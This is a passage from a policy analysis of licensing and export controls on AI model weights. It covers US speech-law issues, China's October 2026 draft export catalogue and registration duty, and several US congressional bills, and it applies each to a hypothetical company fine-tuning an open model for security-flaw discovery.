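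| Judicial review | No ordinary review, only constitutional claims and claims that Commerce had no power at all | The same |
| Burden on the government | The exporter had to apply | Anthropic had to apply |

The 2025 rule's defects probably would not have mattered much, because the rule did not require a licence to publish weights. A researcher who wanted to send unpublished weights to one colleague in India would have had a better complaint, since the judges in *Bernstein* held that cutting a speaker off from a foreign audience still restricts speech. But that researcher could have avoided needing a licence by publishing the weights.

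The June letter is harder to assess. Anthropic was selling access to its models and had no plans to publish the weights, so the strongest speech claim concerned the models' answers and the people who wanted to receive them. Legion wanted those answers, but it relied on the statutory protection for informational materials and dropped its case before any ruling. Commerce's unlimited discretion would be a serious weakness if a court decided that the letter restricted expression. The letter applied to a single company that was already in a public dispute with the Pentagon, and a company challenging that discretion would not have to prove that Commerce meant to retaliate. If the court decided that access to a model is only a commercial service, the *Freedman* safeguards would not apply.

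A licensing law for open weights could easily include most of the safeguards. Congress could set a test score, a 60-day deadline and a right to a quick hearing. The deadline poses a problem, because under *Freedman* a film board that does not act in time must let the cinema show the film. The board can still stop later showings if it makes a mistake, but an agency that misses its deadline cannot retrieve the released weights. The Fifth Circuit gave weight to this problem when it refused to let Defense Distributed publish during its lawsuit. The government could ask a court for a similar temporary order against a developer if it did so before the deadline and had some evidence about the model. To do this reliably, the agency would have to keep the list of licensed models short and could not require a separate application for every checkpoint and adapter.

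## What would China's draft controls and the bills in Congress bring under approval?

On October 16, 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft list of technologies that companies would need a licence to export or could not export at all. The list covers the weights, key checkpoints and source code of the most advanced AI models. Members of the US Congress have proposed several bills on advanced models, some of which would require the government to review a model before its release.

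One example can be used to compare the proposals. Suppose a company in either Shenzhen or Ohio, with $20 million in annual revenue, downloads Kimi K3, Moonshot's open model with 2.8 trillion weights. It trains the model further to find security flaws in banking software and wants to publish the new weights for anyone to download. Moonshot's licence allows this.

### What China's draft lists

The two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. Exporters need a licence for a restricted technology and cannot export a prohibited one. Twenty-three of the additions concern AI. Six of these would be prohibited and 17 restricted, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis of the draft by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

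According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the prohibited technologies include large models trained on China's "core data" (information whose leak could do especially serious harm to the country) and offered as a service, AI that writes and disguises malicious code well enough to attack critical systems, and high-performance agents for settings such as defence. The restricted technologies include methods for planning agents' tasks and coordinating several agents, AI-assisted discovery of software flaws, certain chip designs, and the software that links clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips.

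The restricted entry that matters most to model developers covers the "core technologies" of a large model. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026) lists these as the weights, key checkpoints, underlying source code, architecture design, and techniques for training a model or running it more efficiently. Unlike the 2025 US rule, the entry therefore covers training code as well as weights. Neither ChinaTalk nor Akin lists adapters, but an adapter consists of weights, and the ministries could treat it as part of the model it modifies.

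A model falls under this entry if it meets any one of three tests:

- its training took at least 10^26 operations
- it has at least 2 trillion weights
- it ranks in the global top ten at the time of export

The computing threshold is the one BIS used in 2025, and no Chinese model released by October 20 had reached it. The most computing used to train any of them was about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, had more than 2 trillion weights.

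The difference comes from a design called mixture of experts, which uses only a small part of the model for each word it processes. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion weights but, as its name indicates, uses about 95 billion at a time. If Alibaba trained it on 30 trillion tokens, BIS's formula would give 1.7 × 10^25 operations, about a sixth of the threshold. If the model used all its weights each time, the formula would give 4.3 × 10^26. Counting total weights avoids this problem, but ChinaTalk expects that some developers could keep their models just under 2 trillion.

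The top-ten test is much less definite. Developers must consider public rankings of overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide use, safety, training efficiency "or others", and the draft does not name a ranking body. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, gives the example of DeepInfer, software that helps models run more efficiently. The Chinese company DeepSeek released it four days after the ministries published the draft. DeepInfer supports a model that ranked first for use on the marketplace OpenRouter. If the ministries accept that ranking, DeepInfer could count as a core technology of a top-ten model.

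### Remote use, foreign servers and open release

The Ministry of Commerce said in a question-and-answer statement, reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), that the main question is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside it. Whether supplying a model on the restricted list requires approval therefore depends on how it is supplied.

| What the developer does | Treatment under the draft |
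|---|---|
| Answers foreign customers through a website, app or programming interface | Outside the control on model technology |
| Puts a lightweight version on a customer's device | Outside the control on model technology |
| Runs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence available |
| Gives a foreign customer the weights to run | Licence needed |
| Publishes the weights | Automatic licence available |
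| Exports weights that are already public | No licence |

The draft therefore leaves out remote use. In the United States, Commerce restricted remote use in its June letter to Anthropic, and the House has voted to let BIS regulate it through the Remote Access Security Act. A Chinese developer can sell a model's outputs worldwide while keeping the weights in China. Jincheng Tongda & Neal caution that the exclusion does not cover technical documents or model files that a developer supplies with the service. They also warn developers against relying on the label "on-device", because the ministry has not defined how light a lightweight model must be.

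The draft is stricter in form on open release than the 2025 US rule, which did not cover published weights. A Chinese developer would need a licence to publish a restricted model, although the ministry says it will issue one almost as soon as the developer reports the release. It is unclear how long this would take in practice. Colville notes that China has no established procedure for automatic licences on technology, and that its automatic licences for imported goods usually take ten working days. The ministry's statement gives no grounds for refusing an automatic licence and no way to appeal a refusal.

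### The registration already in force

The licensing rules are still a draft, but the ministries have required exporters to register exports of all 40 technologies since October 16. The requirement lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect and includes exports that were already under way. Exporters must register when they transfer ownership of a technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or let a foreign entity take over the company that owns or controls it. The ministry can add other cases.

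ChinaTalk connects the rule on takeovers to Manus, a Chinese developer of AI agents that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, but the deal was reversed after a Chinese security review. Under the new rules, the government could apply export controls to a similar sale, and the company would remain under Chinese jurisdiction even after moving abroad.

The registration form asks for the recipient, the intended use and the technology's secrecy grade. It also asks about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases. Registration lets the ministry see what companies are exporting before it decides what to license, but does not itself require approval. On October 22, an account run by China's state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and licensing deals abroad, according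 to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*.

### The company in Shenzhen

If the company in the example is in Shenzhen, the original Kimi K3 weights are exempt because Moonshot has already published them. The new weights are not exempt because they are not yet public, and at 2.8 trillion they meet the weight-count test however little training the company has added. The European Commission treats a company as the provider of a modified model only if the modification uses at least roughly a third of the computing used to train the original. Under the draft, the company would have to obtain an automatic licence before publishing. For now, it would probably have to register, since publishing under an open licence authorizes people abroad to use the weights, though it would have no single recipient to name on the form.

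The purpose of the further training creates a second problem. AI-assisted discovery of software flaws is restricted if it meets certain benchmarks, and the automatic licence would be available for that too. But if the model can also write malicious code well enough to meet the prohibited entry, the company could not publish it at all. The same training could improve both abilities, so the company would have to test the model for attacks it was never meant to carry out.

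The draft would also restrict a model trained on "important data", a less sensitive category than core data, if its developer offers the model as a service. A model is exempt if important data makes up no more than 0.1% of its training data, adds little to core research abilities in the field, and does not reappear in the model's answers, and if the developer has taken the necessary security measures. Important data that is lawfully public is also exempt.

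When a company trains an existing model further, the result of the 0.1% test depends on which data it counts. If it adds 5 billion tokens of important data to a base model trained on 5.7 trillion tokens, as Olmo 3 was, the important data is just under 0.09% of the combined total, but it could be all of the data the company itself used.

### Objections to the draft and the ministry's answers

Colville argues that the ministries have gained a way to delay or block open releases, even if they now approve them automatically. He also sees the licence as a blow to the principles of open-source developers, who are used to checking each other's work and publishing when they choose. ChinaTalk points out that companies have a reason to rush out large models before the list becomes final, because models already public will be exempt.

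In The National's *China targets AI technology exports with new controls* (2026), Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics calls China's announcement of the draft controls "extremely expansive", but adds that export controls usually do not mean an export ban. Ting Peng, a trade lawyer in Shenzhen, warns that the registration duty could affect company takeovers and the restructuring of intellectual property.

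The ministry replies that it consulted the main companies, that most AI technology will remain freely exportable, and that it will remove technologies from the list as they become outdated. It also describes the controls as precise, which is fair for the thresholds on computing and weights because a developer can check them before training. The top-ten test is not precise, because a developer's duties could change overnight when a website updates its rankings.

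### The bills in Congress

American developers currently have no general duty to get approval for a new model. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, which set up voluntary testing, states that the arrangement does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The Commerce Department still used its separate export powers against Anthropic ten days later.

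Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. As introduced, it would not require developers to get permission before a release. Developers of the largest and most capable models would have to disclose details of those models, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and let independent organisations review their work (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The bill grew from a June draft under which the government would license those reviewers, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

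In November, Trahan outlined a revised version. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares it with two other proposals, the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Trahan's version has no binding federal safety standards. If it also lacks a precise definition of "dangerous", developers would have the same difficulty they had with the June letter.

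The MONITOR Act comes closest to ordinary licensing, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to others. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

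The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model before its first release, and again before deploying it after a "substantial" modification. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to check whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deployment, but could deploy the model without them if the government missed its deadline.

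### The company in Ohio

Whether the company would need approval in Ohio depends on how an "advanced" or "covered" model is defined. If the threshold were 10^26 training operations, its model would almost certainly be exempt, because Kimi K3 took fewer and the further training would add relatively little. A revenue test would probably exempt the company too. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the June draft behind the FRONTIER Act covered only developers with more than $50 million in gross revenue.

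Revenue and computing thresholds spare small companies the cost of a review, but they would also let a small company publish a more dangerous version of an open model without any check. A capability test could bring such a version under review. Kimi K3 completed the British and American testers' simulated network attack once in ten attempts, and a version trained to find security flaws might do better. Legislators could close the gap by requiring a short capability test of any modified version of a very large model, whatever the size of the company that made it.

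Under the American AI Security Act, the company would have to submit its model if Commerce's regulations counted Kimi K3 as a covered model and the further training as a substantial modification. The NSA might then recommend a filter that blocks requests for working attacks, but this would do little for open weights, because users run the model without the developer's filters. Only a recommendation to delay or cancel publication would be likely to work. If the NSA missed its deadline, the company could publish without the result, and the agency could not undo the release.

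A developer blocked under one of these bills might get more judicial review than Anthropic could have had in June. Commerce's functions under its export statute are exempt from ordinary review, but that exemption would not automatically cover a new licensing law. Unless Congress wrote a similar one, the developer could ask a court to decide whether the refusal was arbitrary.

Other bills would affect the company less directly. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down their systems. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, and it applies to operators that sell access only if they earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. The Ohio company earns far less, and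 it could not shut down copies on other people's computers. Gottheimer's China FIREWALL Act would bar federal agencies from buying software that relies on Chinese open-weight models, so the company could publish its version of Kimi K3 but could not sell it to the government.

| Instrument | Status | What the example company would have to do before publishing |
|---|---|---|
| China's interim registration | In force | Probably register, without needing approval |
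| China's revised catalogue | Draft | Get an automatic licence, or not publish if the model meets a prohibited entry |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced | Bill | Nothing that requires approval |
| MONITOR Act | Proposal | Get approval if the new version counts as an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Prepare for liability if the model harms others |
| American AI Security Act | Bill | Submit to an NSA review of up to 60 days if the modification is substantial |

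### Objections to the bills and their prospects

President Trump has repeatedly rejected calls for more AI regulation and prefers voluntary commitments. Schiff disagrees, arguing that companies face too much pressure from profit and competition to police themselves, as MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reports. A company that delays a model for safety testing can lose customers to one that does not. Gottheimer says private testing firms can help but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government.

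The government may lack the capacity too. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) argues, about another plan for reviewing models before release, that such a requirement has real force only if the testing agency has enough staff and tools to keep pace with every advanced release. Testing might be manageable with about five leading laboratories, but far less so if the agency also had to review modified versions of open models. Reviewing even one in a thousand of the models on Hugging Face would mean about 2,900 reviews.

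The FRONTIER Act has drawn different objections. The industry group NetChoice said the June draft's audit and data-sharing rules could expose trade secrets. Some safety advocates objected more to its overriding state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought this provision would make it do more harm than good. Trahan's revision answers Bullock's objection by keeping state laws that are more protective than the federal one, but it gives up much of what the industry wanted from a federal law, a single set of national rules.

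None of the bills had become law by early December. Obernolte had hoped for a House vote that month, but sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January. Democrats will then control both chambers, with 56 seats in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most bills need 60 votes there to overcome a filibuster, and Trump could veto any that pass.
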